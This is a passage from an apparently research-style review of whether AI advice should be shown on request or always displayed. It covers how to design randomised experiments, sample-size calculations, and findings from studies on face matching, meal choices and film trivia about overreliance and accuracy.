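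Users can have good reason to request advice when they are already confident. Liang and colleagues think that students sometimes asked on easy trials, where they already knew the answer, to check the algorithm. Pescetelli and Yeung propose in *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* that users without feedback judge an AI by its answers on the cases they feel sure about. If so, miscalibration also distorts their view of the AI, because a user who is confidently wrong counts the AI's correct answer as a mistake, trusts it less and asks less often. Teams should therefore look at early requests separately before treating high-confidence requests as wasted.

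The analysis needs more data than a typical pilot collects. With 200 cases in a band and 70% of the answers right, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, before accounting for the similarity between cases from the same person, which widens it. One person with 80 cases has only about 16 in each band, which gives a margin of about 22 points. Individual results are therefore better reported as a single measure of consistency, like the one in the experiment with the boxes, than as separate curves.

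### Whether rating confidence changes behaviour

Asking people how sure they are might change whether they request advice. Rating their confidence could make people notice a doubt and ask for help, and someone who has just claimed to be 90% sure may feel foolish asking. Both effects would tie requests more closely to stated confidence than they are in normal use. Participants rated their confidence on every trial in the experiment with the boxes and before every event in the planning experiment, so we can't tell from either study how large the effect is. The steep fall in requests from 80% to zero may be partly due to the ratings.

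A team can measure the effect of the rating by randomly assigning half of its test users to a version without it, then comparing how often the two groups ask for advice on cases known to be easy or hard. Both versions should keep the first answer, because committing to an answer may also change behaviour. Assigning people is better than assigning cases, since someone who rates their confidence on every other case may start thinking about it on all of them. If the rating improves people's choice of when to ask, the team may want to keep it in the finished tool as a small cognitive forcing function. If it makes no difference, the team can collect it in the live tool on a random tenth of cases, along with the first answer.

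Without confidence ratings, researchers have to infer confidence from behaviour, as Kokje and colleagues did in their on-request experiments. In a study by Pescetelli and colleagues, 78% of the average participant's requests came on trials with below-median confidence, so a request is a fair sign of doubt. But only 59% of the trials on which people declined advice had above-median confidence, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so the lack of a request is weak evidence that the user felt sure.

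## Running a fair comparison with always-on display

A team can test whether hiding the advice helps on its own task by running a randomised experiment, which assigns people to each display by chance. The basic plan has five steps.

1. Draw a sample of cases from those the tool will handle, establish the correct answers, and store the AI's recommendation for every case.
2. Randomly assign participants to one of three groups, or arms: no AI, always-on display or on-request display. Tell the two groups with AI the same things about its accuracy.
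3. Let people in the on-request arm ask as often as they like.
4. Compare the arms on all cases, including those where nobody asked.
5. To learn what the advice does once people ask for it, add a fourth arm that sometimes overrides the user's choice at random.

The choice of cases can decide the result in advance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews and found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also using the participants' judgement. On such a task, an experiment can only confirm that people should follow the AI. The mix of easy and hard cases matters too. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI on the records of 6,928 patients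 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI's recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but not on some kinds of complex case.

### What the no-AI arm is for

A study comparing two displays needs a no-AI arm to tell whether either is better than no AI at all, even though dropping that arm would save a third of the participants. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 critical care physicians up to six difficult sepsis cases, with AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case. Physicians chose well in 56.3% of decisions when they saw a single recommended treatment, 42.9% when they saw a list of treatments to avoid, and 47.1% when they saw no advice. Neither format differed detectably from no advice, though the single recommendation would have looked like a success if compared only with the list.

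In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could consult a language model answered more questions than people who couldn't, but were right less often. An experiment that compared only two ways of offering the model, without a no-AI arm, could not have shown this. It also couldn't distinguish errors caused by the advice from errors that people and the AI would both make independently.

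A simpler option is to have everyone do some cases unaided. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians judged three cases alone before the AI appeared. But people improve or tire as a session goes on, so early cases aren't fully comparable to later ones. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), an experiment with sliding-block puzzles, had everyone solve two puzzles unaided and still kept a separate arm with no help. Placing the unaided case at random among the others, as in the sepsis experiment, addresses practice and fatigue, but participants then judge that case just after seeing AI advice.

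The three main arms should not ask for a first answer before the advice appears. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* argues for collecting one, because crowdworkers who see a question and its advice together have little reason to engage and may over-rely on the advice. This is a fair concern, but an always-on display at work also shows the two together, so asking for an answer first would test a different display. The no-AI arm can supply the unaided answers instead.

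### Why asked and unasked cases differ

Within the on-request arm, comparing the cases where people asked for advice with the rest is misleading, because people mostly ask about cases they find hard. Suppose again that people ask only about the 40 hard cases in every 100. They would get 60% of these right alone, but they follow an AI that is right on 70% of them. If they get 95% of the easy cases right, the advice seems to have lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points, when it actually raised accuracy on the hard cases by 10.

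Selection can also make advice look better than it is. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied 52,000 people on a chess website where an AI would analyse any finished game on request. Players who used the analysis seemed to improve, but the gains disappeared once Riedl and Bogert accounted for motivation, because motivated players requested analysis more often and would have improved more anyway.

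The no-AI arm doesn't show which cases people would have asked about, because nobody in it had a button to press. *Zero to Hero* (2021) describes the same problem in tests of website features that appear only when a user triggers them. A team can still compare accuracy over all cases in each arm. In the example, accuracy is 85% with the button and 81% without it. If the 4-point gain comes entirely from the 40% of cases where people asked, the advice added 4 / 0.4 = 10 points on those cases. This is called an instrumental-variable estimate.

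Dividing by the request rate assumes that the button has no effect on cases where nobody presses it. That would be false if people looked less carefully because they knew they could ask for help. The division also multiplies the margin of error by 2.5 here, and would multiply it by ten if people asked on only a tenth of cases.

### Randomising after the choice

A more direct remedy is to ask whether the user wants the advice, then usually follow that choice but do the opposite on a random share of cases. The interface needs two buttons, "See the advice" and "Decide without it", so that it records a choice on every case.

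| User's choice | Advice appears | No advice appears |
|---|---|---|
| See the advice | The usual reply | A random refusal |
| Decide without it | A random forced display | The usual result |

The two cells in each row can be compared fairly because people are assigned to them at random. The top row gives the effect of advice on people who wanted it, and the bottom row gives its effect on people who would not have asked, including those who are confidently wrong. If forced advice makes this second group more accurate, that counts in favour of always showing it. However, they see the advice after first looking at the case without it, so the result doesn't include any anchoring that an always-on display would cause.

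*E-TRIALS* (Siedahmed, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method on a homework website, in experiments comparing two kinds of hint for students who ask for help with maths problems. Every student sees the same "Get Help" button, so they can't know which kind of hint they will get until they first press it. The researchers could therefore drop the students who never asked, 400 in one experiment and 477 in another, without biasing the comparison. If one group had lost more marks for asking, its stronger students might have stopped asking, and the students who still asked would no longer have been comparable with those in the other group.

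This protection covers only the first press, because after that students know what kind of help they get. For AI advice, randomizing again at every request solves this problem, since chance then decides whether each request gets a reply, regardless of what happened before.

Refusing requests for advice may be unacceptable in real work. *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2022) describes medical trials that give patients with a strong preference the treatment they want and randomize only the others. A decision aid could let users mark a request as essential and always answer it. The result would apply only to the other requests, where advice may matter least.

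### What refusals teach people

People whose requests are refused may stop asking. The comparison between answered and refused requests is still valid, but the mix of people asking changes, and the request rate no longer reflects a normal on-request display. The lottery therefore belongs in a fourth arm. The difference in request rates between the two on-request arms shows how much refusals discourage people from asking.

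The closest evidence on how people react to missing advice comes from Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They analysed 455 people who each made eight personal-finance decisions. One group got AI advice every time. The other saw "No advice available" instead on two randomly chosen decisions, but everyone got advice on the last two. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, those who had experienced gaps in advice accepted it on the last two decisions 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who had not. Among the rest, acceptance was 68.1% with gaps and 73.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

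Withholding advice can therefore make some people more willing to follow it, which would distort the follow rate as well as the request rate. But participants in this experiment did not have to request advice, and the instructions said that the AI gave it when it judged its input beneficial. Someone whose request is refused without explanation may conclude that the AI is unsure about the case or that the tool is broken. It is better to tell participants in advance that some requests will be refused at random, and to keep the refusals rare or save them for the final block of cases.

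### How many people it takes

Suppose a team expects the on-request display to reduce agreement with the AI on wrong-AI cases from 70% to 60%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size (80% power), using a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of independent answers needed in each arm is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.6, n is about 353.

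Only cases where the AI is wrong count towards this number, which rises when each person judges several of them because one person's answers tend to be correlated. With four such cases per person and a correlation of 0.2, the team must multiply the number by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6, which gives about 565 answers, or 141 people per arm. A correlation of 0.4 would raise this to about 194 people per arm, so a pilot should estimate the correlation. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* calculated that it needed about 200 answers per condition, and recruited 100 people per condition to answer two questions each on every task. This treats each person's two answers as independent, so the experiment had somewhat less power than planned.

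An AI that is rarely wrong makes the experiment expensive. The table assumes that everyone judges 20 cases.

| AI accuracy | Wrong-AI cases per person | People per arm | Judgements per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 141 | 2,800 |
| 90% | 2 | 212 | 4,200 |
| 95% | 1 | 353 | 7,100 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 1,765 | 35,300 |

The usual solution is to include more cases where the AI is wrong than people would normally see. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, half of the advice was wrong. The team running the comparison can then combine the measured rates with the AI's real accuracy in the accuracy formula. Frequent errors may make people unusually suspicious, so it is safer to raise the share of errors only moderately and to give no feedback during the test.

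Overall accuracy is even harder to measure precisely. Detecting a fall from 82% to 80.5% would take about 10,600 independent answers per arm. Most teams can't collect that many, and should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter to them. If the confidence interval includes losses that large, the experiment has not shown that the displays are equally good.

The refusal lottery needs its own sample-size calculation because it uses only the cases where people ask for advice. Suppose that when the AI is wrong, people who ask make the same error as the AI 80% of the time if the system shows the advice and 70% if it withholds it. Detecting this difference would take about 580 requests on cases where the AI is wrong if the system refuses half of them, and about 980 if it refuses a fifth. These figures don't allow for correlation. If people ask on 30% of cases, getting 980 requests requires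 nearly 3,300 cases where the AI is wrong.

### What to preregister

Preregistration means publishing the measures and the analysis plan before collecting data, so that nobody can choose the most flattering result afterwards.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Arms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases with a right final answer | All |
| Agreement with the AI when it is wrong | Share of wrong-AI cases where the final answer matches the AI's, seen or not | All; the no-AI arm gives the unaided errors that match |
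| Underreliance | Share of right-AI cases with a wrong final answer, divided into advice rejected and advice never seen | Always-on and on-request |
| Request rate | Separately for right-AI and wrong-AI cases | On-request |
| Follow rate | Separately for right-AI and wrong-AI cases | Always-on and on-request |
| Time | From the case appearing to the final answer, on every case | All |

The main outcome should be accuracy, or the expected loss from errors if some are worse than others. It should never be the follow rate, which covers every case in the always-on arm but only the cases where users asked for advice in the on-request arm, and so brings back the selection problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, also points out that people can rely heavily on an accurate AI by simply complying with it.

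Some common measures don't fit this experiment. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes one that counts how often people switch from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one, which can't be calculated when nobody gives a first answer. The approach in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* may still work if the no-AI arm supplies the human answers. It separates the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from following it on the wrong cases. In a reanalysis of an experiment with law-school admission questions, people followed the AI too often, but this caused little of the loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong cases, which a display that only made people follow the AI less often would not have fixed.

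The plan should also keep everyone in the analysis, including people who never requested advice. Wolczynski and colleagues recruited 600 people and excluded 145, some of them for failing a check on instructions that differed between the groups. They preregistered these exclusions, but if one group's instructions are harder, the check can still remove more careless people from that group. Attention checks are safer before random assignment.

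### Same people or different people

In a within-person design, each participant uses both displays in separate blocks, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out. With 20 cases each, an AI that is right 80% of the time and the same correlation of 0.2, a study of about 141 people could detect the fall from 70% to 60%. A between-person design, in which each person uses one display, needs 282 people across both arms.

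The drawback of the within-person design is that one block affects the next. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people required to use an AI on early tasks were more likely to choose to use it later. Participants who start with the always-on display might therefore ask for advice more often in the on-request block than real users would. Randomising the order balances this effect across the group but doesn't remove it. The between-person design is better when there are plenty of participants, since real users will normally have only one display. If participants are scarce, the within-person design is a reasonable compromise, with a separate analysis of everyone's first block.

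Experiments in a real workplace have a further problem, because people can choose which work to include. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had software developers list their own tasks and then randomly allowed or banned AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Hiding advice behind a button is much milder than a ban, but a lender who dislikes the button could still put off difficult applications. The team should fix the list of cases before the random assignment and include every listed case in the analysis.

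### Lay participants and professionals

Testing lay participants on an easy task can show whether people notice the button and understand the instructions, but their request and follow rates are unlikely to carry over to professionals. In the finance experiment, the same gaps in advice affected people who rated themselves as skilled differently from people who didn't, and a lay sample contains few of the former. Even that result may not hold for financial advisers, because the participants were members of the public rating their own skill.

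Simple tasks also leave out some of what professionals do with advice. The sepsis physicians had 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case. Those who saw a single recommendation would have chosen well only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed it. They chose well 56.3% of the time, partly by choosing treatments close to a poor recommendation. In a task where the only answers are "match" and "mismatch", people can accept or reject the advice but can't adjust it.

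But professionals are harder to recruit. Sivaraman and colleagues took seven weeks to collect responses from 247 physicians, who each judged at most six cases. A team with only 40 specialists can use lay participants to fix the interface and estimate the correlation, then run a within-person experiment with the specialists that includes extra cases where the AI is wrong. With four such cases per display and the same correlation of 0.2, the experiment could reliably detect a fall of about 13 points in agreement with wrong AI advice, but not a fall of 10 points.

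## What the comparisons found on overreliance and accuracy

In direct comparisons with always-on displays, showing AI advice only on request has sometimes reduced people's overreliance but has not clearly improved their overall accuracy. In the three main experiments, the AI was right on 75% of the meals, 92.5% of the face pairs and almost none of the film trivia questions, respectively. Only the face experiment randomly assigned people to an on-request or an always-on display and reported separate results for each, so it deserves the most weight.

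### Meal choices: fewer copied mistakes, no more right answers

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, each participant answered two blocks of questions, with a different display in each block. Each block had 12 scored questions. The simulated AI was wrong on three of them, where it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing the one with the second most. Participants chose an ingredient to remove and then a replacement, each from a list of about ten, so the researchers could score either the first choice or the complete answer. The analysis covered 199 people, excluding those who kept removing ingredients that weren't on the plate and those who had seen only displays that the paper doesn't report.

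The analysis compares a group of two always-on designs with a group of three forcing designs. One of the always-on designs also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The forcing designs showed the suggestion on request, after a first answer or after 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, people removed the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time with the always-on designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They found the true main source of carbohydrates 8% of the time with the always-on designs, 27% with the forcing designs and 49% with no AI. The forcing designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

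Overall performance did not improve. The table's rows for cases where the AI was right are approximate, because they are calculated from the other two figures and the AI's 75% accuracy.

| Share of right choices | No AI | Always-on designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of carbohydrates, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
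| Complete answer, all cases | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI right (calculated) | 17% | 46% | 41% |

With the forcing designs, people scored 19 points higher on the quarter of cases where the AI was wrong and about 5 points lower on the three-quarters where it was right, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out. By the break-even rule, forcing designs would help people find the main source of carbohydrates only if the AI were right less than about 80% of the time. For the complete answer, the threshold falls to about 55%, because people who rejected a wrong suggestion often failed to find the best replacement.

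People often recommend an on-request display because of the 16-point fall in overreliance, but that figure is an average over three forcing designs. The paper gives no separate figure for the on-request display and doesn't report how often people clicked the button. If on-request users had agreed with the wrong AI 58% of the time and users of the other two designs 43%, the average would still be 48%, but the on-request display would have cut overreliance by only 6 points. The other two designs eventually show the suggestion on every case, so there is no strong reason to expect all three to have the same effect.

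Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the forcing designs, but their experiment was too small to rule out large ones. Their analysis of cases where the AI was wrong covers 663 answers from five designs. With three answers per person per design, that is about 130 answers from 44 people for each design. If one person's answers have a correlation of 0.2, as the earlier sample-size examples assumed, a comparison of two groups that size would reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. An on-request design could therefore have been much weaker than the others without the difference being statistically significant.

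### Who gained from the forcing designs

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants at the median score on a four-question test of need for cognition. Among the high scorers, the forcing designs cut agreement with the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the low scorers, agreement fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. Without the forcing designs, the low scorers agreed with the wrong AI less than the high scorers did, but they were no better at catching its errors, because they more often chose a different wrong ingredient to remove.

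Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing designs may widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the main source of carbohydrates, from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers. High scorers improved more on the complete answer, from 2% to 11%, while low scorers went from 3% to about 6%. The researchers tested the high-scoring and low-scoring halves separately, and a significant result in one half but not the other doesn't show that the halves differ.

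*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) included advice on request as a separate condition, but used the data to train an algorithm to learn which kind of help worked best for which people and questions. In the first stage, 142 people chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Depending on the question, they got no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation and explanation only on request.

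To maximise accuracy on the current question, the algorithm mostly showed the AI's recommendation automatically when it was right and gave no help when it was wrong. It could do this because its data included whether the AI was right, which isn't known in real use. With that information, there is little need for on-request advice, which lets users guess when the AI will help. To maximise learning, measured by later questions without AI, the algorithm chose on-request help and explanations without recommendations more often for people low in need for cognition than for people high in it. But in a test with 316 new people, neither group learned detectably more with these choices than when the recommendation was always shown.

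### Face pairs: a small trade in both directions

The first face experiment by Kokje and colleagues tests the on-request display most directly. Each of the 80 participants used both displays, for 80 pairs each. Participants asked for the verdict on 26.5% of the pairs where it was hidden. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and the pairs assigned to each.

Overall accuracy did not differ detectably. The odds of a right answer were 7% lower with the on-request display, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% lower to 5% higher. For a typical participant judging a typical pair, that interval runs from a loss of about 1 percentage point to a gain of 0.2. Averaged over all pairs, including the hard ones, the possible loss would be a little larger, perhaps 1.5 points. These results rule out a large effect in either direction.

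The on-request display seemed to change which pairs people got wrong. Participants did slightly worse with it when the AI was right, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). They did better with it when the AI was wrong, but that difference was not significant. The evidence that the display's effect depended on whether the AI was right is stronger (p = 0.014) than the evidence for either effect alone.

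Kokje and colleagues report odds ratios in the text. These are hard to picture, so the table converts them into the chance that a typical participant would judge a typical pair correctly.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always-on | 95.7% | About 70% |
| On-request, all pairs | 94.9% | About 77% |
| On-request, verdict requested | 97.1% | About 62% |
| On-request, verdict not requested | 94.1% | About 81% |

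Showing advice only on request helped participants when the AI was wrong, because on most pairs they never saw its mistake. On the pairs where they asked, they were more likely to be right when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, they did worst of all on average, although the difference from the always-on display could be due to chance. They also agreed with the AI more often after asking than when the verdict appeared automatically, mainly on pairs where it was right. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people ask when they can't decide, so asking doesn't protect them from overreliance. This is plausible, but participants chose which pairs to ask about, so the last two rows mix the effect of the verdict with the effect of that choice.

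On these figures, the on-request display lost less than a point when the AI was right and gained 6 or 7 when it was wrong. By the break-even rule, the two displays would do equally well at an AI accuracy of roughly 90%. The model's accuracy was 92.5%, which explains why the results were about equal. The threshold is very uncertain because each participant saw only six wrong verdicts with each display. Kokje and colleagues say that they kept the AI's true error rate to make the task realistic, and that this left too few errors to study well. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so by itself it can't show whether either display was better than working alone.

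### Advice only when the AI disagrees

In Kokje and colleagues' disagreement-only experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs alone, 40 with the always-on display and 40 with the disagreement-only display. Both displays made them more accurate than they were alone. Accuracy was 93.2% with the disagreement-only display and 92.3% with the always-on display, which is not a significant difference. The AI alone scored 92.5%.

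The percentages in the paper are precise enough to recover the number of errors behind them.

| Errors in 3,440 judgements per display | Always-on | Disagreement-only |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (3,182 judgements) | 192 | 138 |
| AI wrong (258 judgements) | 73 | 97 |
| Total | 265 | 235 |

Of the 97 errors in the disagreement-only column, 66 were shared errors, which this display never flags. In the other 31, the participant switched from the right answer to the AI's wrong one.

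Kokje and colleagues attribute the display's poor results on wrong-AI pairs to the 66 unflagged errors, and note that it does better than the always-on display when they exclude those errors. But the exclusion is unfair to the always-on display, where participants must also have met pairs they would have got wrong alone. If these errors are left in for both displays, and people make about 66 errors unaided on these pairs, the wrong verdicts added about 7 errors when they were always on screen and 31 when they appeared as a contradiction.

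The same reasoning applies when the AI was right. Participants' first answers were wrong on 338 of those pairs. After the AI contradicted them, 138 errors remained, so 200 were corrected. The always-on display left 192 errors, which implies about 146 corrections. By this estimate, disagreement-only advice changed people's answers more than always-on advice did, toward both right and wrong answers, even though researchers usually propose it as a way to reduce reliance on AI. One possible reason is that people notice a contradiction but can easily ignore a verdict that is always on screen. Another is that people gave hastier first answers because they knew the system would object to some of them, in which case 66 and 338 are too high as measures of unaided error.

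If these rates held for other models, the disagreement-only display would do better than the always-on display when the AI is right more than about 85% of the time. The on-request display does better with a weaker AI.

Participants also rated their confidence in their final answers when the AI had contradicted them. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they made either kind of error. But when they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, they were no more confident than when they made an error. People may therefore still feel unsure after accepting a good correction.

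### Film questions: what happens when everyone asks

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied an AI that was almost always wrong. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that written sources rarely mention, so a language model would tend to invent an answer. The model was Step 3.5 Flash, and in most of the experiments the advice came from a set of answers it had given earlier. Participants could answer, or decline by writing "I don't know" or leaving the box blank. Some stronger models that the researchers checked were often right on all but the hardest question, so the results show how people respond to bad advice rather than how bad AI advice usually is.

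In four of the five experiments, participants had to ask for the AI's advice. In Study 2, participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and answered 28% of the questions correctly without the AI. With the AI available, their confidence rose to 76 and their accuracy fell to 10%.

Study 3 (843 people) offered AI advice on request and Study 4 (853 people) showed it automatically, but the studies were otherwise the same. Within each study, the researchers randomly assigned people to have the AI or not, and to answer with or without money at stake. With money at stake, a right answer earned $0.10, a wrong one cost $0.10 and "I don't know" cost nothing. Study 3 participants who had the AI asked for advice on an average of 5.27 of the six questions (88%) without money at stake and 4.53 (76%) with it.

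| Group | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3, no AI | 27.8% | 31.7% | 40.5% |
| Study 3, advice on request | 10.5% | 1.7% | 87.8% |
| Study 4, no AI | 27.1% | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Study 4, automatic advice | 7.2% | 1.2% | 91.6% |
| Study 3, no AI, money at stake | 26.9% | 40.7% | 32.4% |
| Study 3, advice on request, money at stake | 16.0% | 7.8% | 76.2% |
| Study 4, no AI, money at stake | 27.1% | 39.3% | 33.6% |
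| Study 4, automatic advice, money at stake | 14.3% | 7.1% | 78.6% |

Showing advice only on request protected people very little. Without money at stake, on-request advice lowered accuracy by 17.3 points and automatic advice lowered it by 19.9. With money at stake, they reduced accuracy by 10.9 and 12.8 points. "I don't know" answers almost disappeared under both displays, even though that was the sensible answer for anyone who had no idea and stood to lose ten cents.

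The researchers recruited people for Studies 3 and 4 separately instead of randomly assigning them to one or the other, so differences in the people or the timing could look like an effect of the display. This makes the comparison between the two displays weaker than the comparisons within each study. Comparing each AI group with the no-AI group from its own study helps, and the no-AI groups were similar. But the difference between losses of 17.3 and 19.9 points is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The difference with money at stake is even smaller. The on-request group in Study 2 had a similar result to the one in Study 3, with 10.0% right answers without money, which is slight further evidence that showing advice only on request helps a little.

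The high request rate is enough to explain why the displays gave such similar results. If people who asked for advice were as accurate as people who saw it automatically, and people who didn't ask were as accurate as people with no AI, on-request accuracy without money at stake would be 9.7% (88% of 7.2% plus 12% of 27.8%). The actual figure was 10.5%. With money at stake, the same calculation gives 17.4%, and the actual figure was 16.0%.

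Most people who saw automatic advice probably just copied it. Two of the 18 prepared AI answers contained something the marking scheme accepts, a green turtle and a white football shirt, though the AI described the shirt as white with dark blue trim. Someone who copied every answer would have scored between 6% and 11%, depending on how strictly the coders marked the shirt. Participants who saw automatic advice without money at stake scored 7.2%.

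Paying participants for accuracy helped more than hiding the advice until they requested it. When the advice appeared automatically, payment raised accuracy from 7.2% to 14.3%. These participants could not avoid seeing the advice, so some of them must have rejected answers they would otherwise have copied. In Study 3, payment also led people to request advice less often, but the gain in accuracy was no larger than with automatic advice.

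The AI's advice was nearly always wrong in both studies, so they measure the benefit of hiding advice but not the harm of hiding correct advice. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is untested whether "I don't know" answers would disappear to the same degree if the AI were usually right.

### A second opinion behind a button

Some related experiments hide something other than the main recommendation, or compare two on-request displays with each other. They show that a button can change behaviour in ways the request rate doesn't measure, but they can't establish which display is better.

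In the third experiment of *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), 336 people judged the sentiment of 20 texts with an AI's recommendation always on screen. The AI was right on 15 of them. Two of the three groups could also press a button to see a second opinion, which they believed came from another crowdworker. One group's second opinions usually agreed with the AI and the other's usually didn't. Only 34% and 39% of these groups ever pressed the button, and they saw second opinions on about 15% of all texts. People asked for one slightly more often when the AI was wrong, but the difference could be due to chance.

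Even so, having the button made people reject the AI's right recommendations significantly more often, and it didn't significantly reduce overreliance or change accuracy. The second opinions people saw can't explain much of the rise in rejections. In the group whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, people saw an opinion that contradicted the AI on only about 3% of the texts it got right, while the reported effect is equivalent to a rise in underreliance of 4 or 5 points. Having the button may have made people think the AI needed checking, even on texts where they didn't press it.

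A further analysis compared people who had asked for a second opinion at least once with similar people who had no button. Among 31 people whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, overreliance was 47%, against 61% for their matches, with no significant rise in underreliance. The researchers consider this promising for second opinions on request. But people who look for a second opinion are probably warier than people who don't, and matching on age, education and similar traits doesn't remove that difference. The result for the whole randomised group is more reliable, and it showed no gain in accuracy.

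*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) tested whether making requests harder lowers accuracy. All 100 participants had to click to see a language model's prediction, and 47 of them had to click twice on some topics. Those 47 viewed fewer predictions than the others on every topic, including those that needed only one click, but their accuracy did not fall. The researchers suggest that the extra click lowered people's opinion of the model in general or raised their opinion of their own ability. Because neither group saw predictions automatically, the experiment shows only that a lower request rate need not reduce accuracy.

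### Why the results differ

A simple benchmark makes the experiments comparable. If people requested advice at random and treated it as they would if it were always on screen, the on-request display would have the same effect as the always-on display, scaled down by the request rate. With requests on 30% of cases, it would give 30% of the benefit of good advice, or 30% of the harm of bad advice. If it gives much more of the benefit than that, people are asking about the cases where the advice helps most.

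The table applies this benchmark to the experiments that report a request rate, including the lie-detection study by von Schenk and colleagues.

| Task | Effect of always-on advice on accuracy | Request rate | Effect of on-request advice | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face pairs | +4.0 points | 27% | About +3.4 points | About 85% |
| Spotting lies | +10.0 points | 31% | +4.3 points | 43% |
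| Film questions | −19.9 points | 88% | −17.3 points | 87% |
| Film questions, money at stake | −12.8 points | 76% | −10.9 points | 85% |

The faces row combines two experiments with different participants. The always-on and unaided accuracy figures come from the disagreement-only experiment, and the small loss from hiding the verdict comes from the on-request experiment. The film rows compare Study 3 with Study 4. For spotting lies, the margins of error are so wide that the true share could be anywhere from none to nearly all.

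In the face experiment, people asked about a quarter of the pairs and still got most of the benefit of the AI's advice. At the low end of the confidence interval, they kept about two-thirds of it. This is good evidence that they asked about the pairs where they needed help, as designers of on-request displays hope. People judging lies asked at a similar rate but probably kept less of the benefit, since a false story doesn't look hard to judge in the way a difficult pair of faces does. The fee may also have put off some people who needed the prediction.

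So the request rate alone doesn't predict how the displays will compare. When people request advice about 90% of the time, as they did on the film questions, the on-request display is almost the same as an always-on one. At lower rates, the result depends on which cases people ask about.

The AI's accuracy matters too, but a poor AI makes hiding the advice more valuable only if users know or suspect that it is poor. The AI was at its worst on the film questions, yet the on-request display recovered only about 3 of the 20 points that people lost. Participants got no feedback and had no way to know that the AI was poor, so they kept asking for advice, much like the puzzle-solvers in the study by Shaw and Nave.

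The tasks also differed in how much accuracy hiding the advice could recover when the AI was wrong. In the meal experiment, people working alone found the main source of carbohydrates in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong, compared with 8% for people who always saw its suggestion. Hiding the suggestion could raise accuracy on those meals by up to 41 percentage points. In the face experiments, people's first answers were right on 74% of the pairs that the model got wrong, and their answers with the verdict on screen were right on 72%. Accuracy on those pairs could have risen by only 2 or 3 points, even if nobody had asked to see a wrong verdict.

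This follows from how the researchers produced the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues chose the errors of a simulated AI, which failed on meals that people found no harder than the rest. Kokje and colleagues used a real model, whose errors overlapped with people's. An experiment with invented errors will therefore tend to overstate how much showing advice only on request reduces harm from wrong advice. A team that tests a prototype with planted errors should check that people working without AI find those cases about as hard as the cases its real model gets wrong.

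None of these experiments varied the AI's accuracy while keeping the task and displays the same, so they only partly separate the possible explanations. The face task combined a strong AI with capable participants who could see which pairs were hard. The film task combined a bad AI with questions most people had little basis for answering. Rerunning the face experiment with a model that is right on 75% of pairs would be informative. If people asked more often and rejected more verdicts, that would suggest they can adapt to a weaker AI. If they still asked about a quarter of the pairs and believed the answers, most of the harm from the extra errors would fall on the pairs where they were least sure.

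## Time, effort and acceptance

In the face and meal experiments, people were about as accurate with advice on request as with advice always on screen. When accuracy is similar, the choice may depend on time and on users' willingness to work with the display. On-request advice could take more or less time than always-on advice. It spares people the reading on most cases, but they have to decide on every case whether to ask, and they may do more of the work themselves than if the advice were already on screen.

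### An invented example

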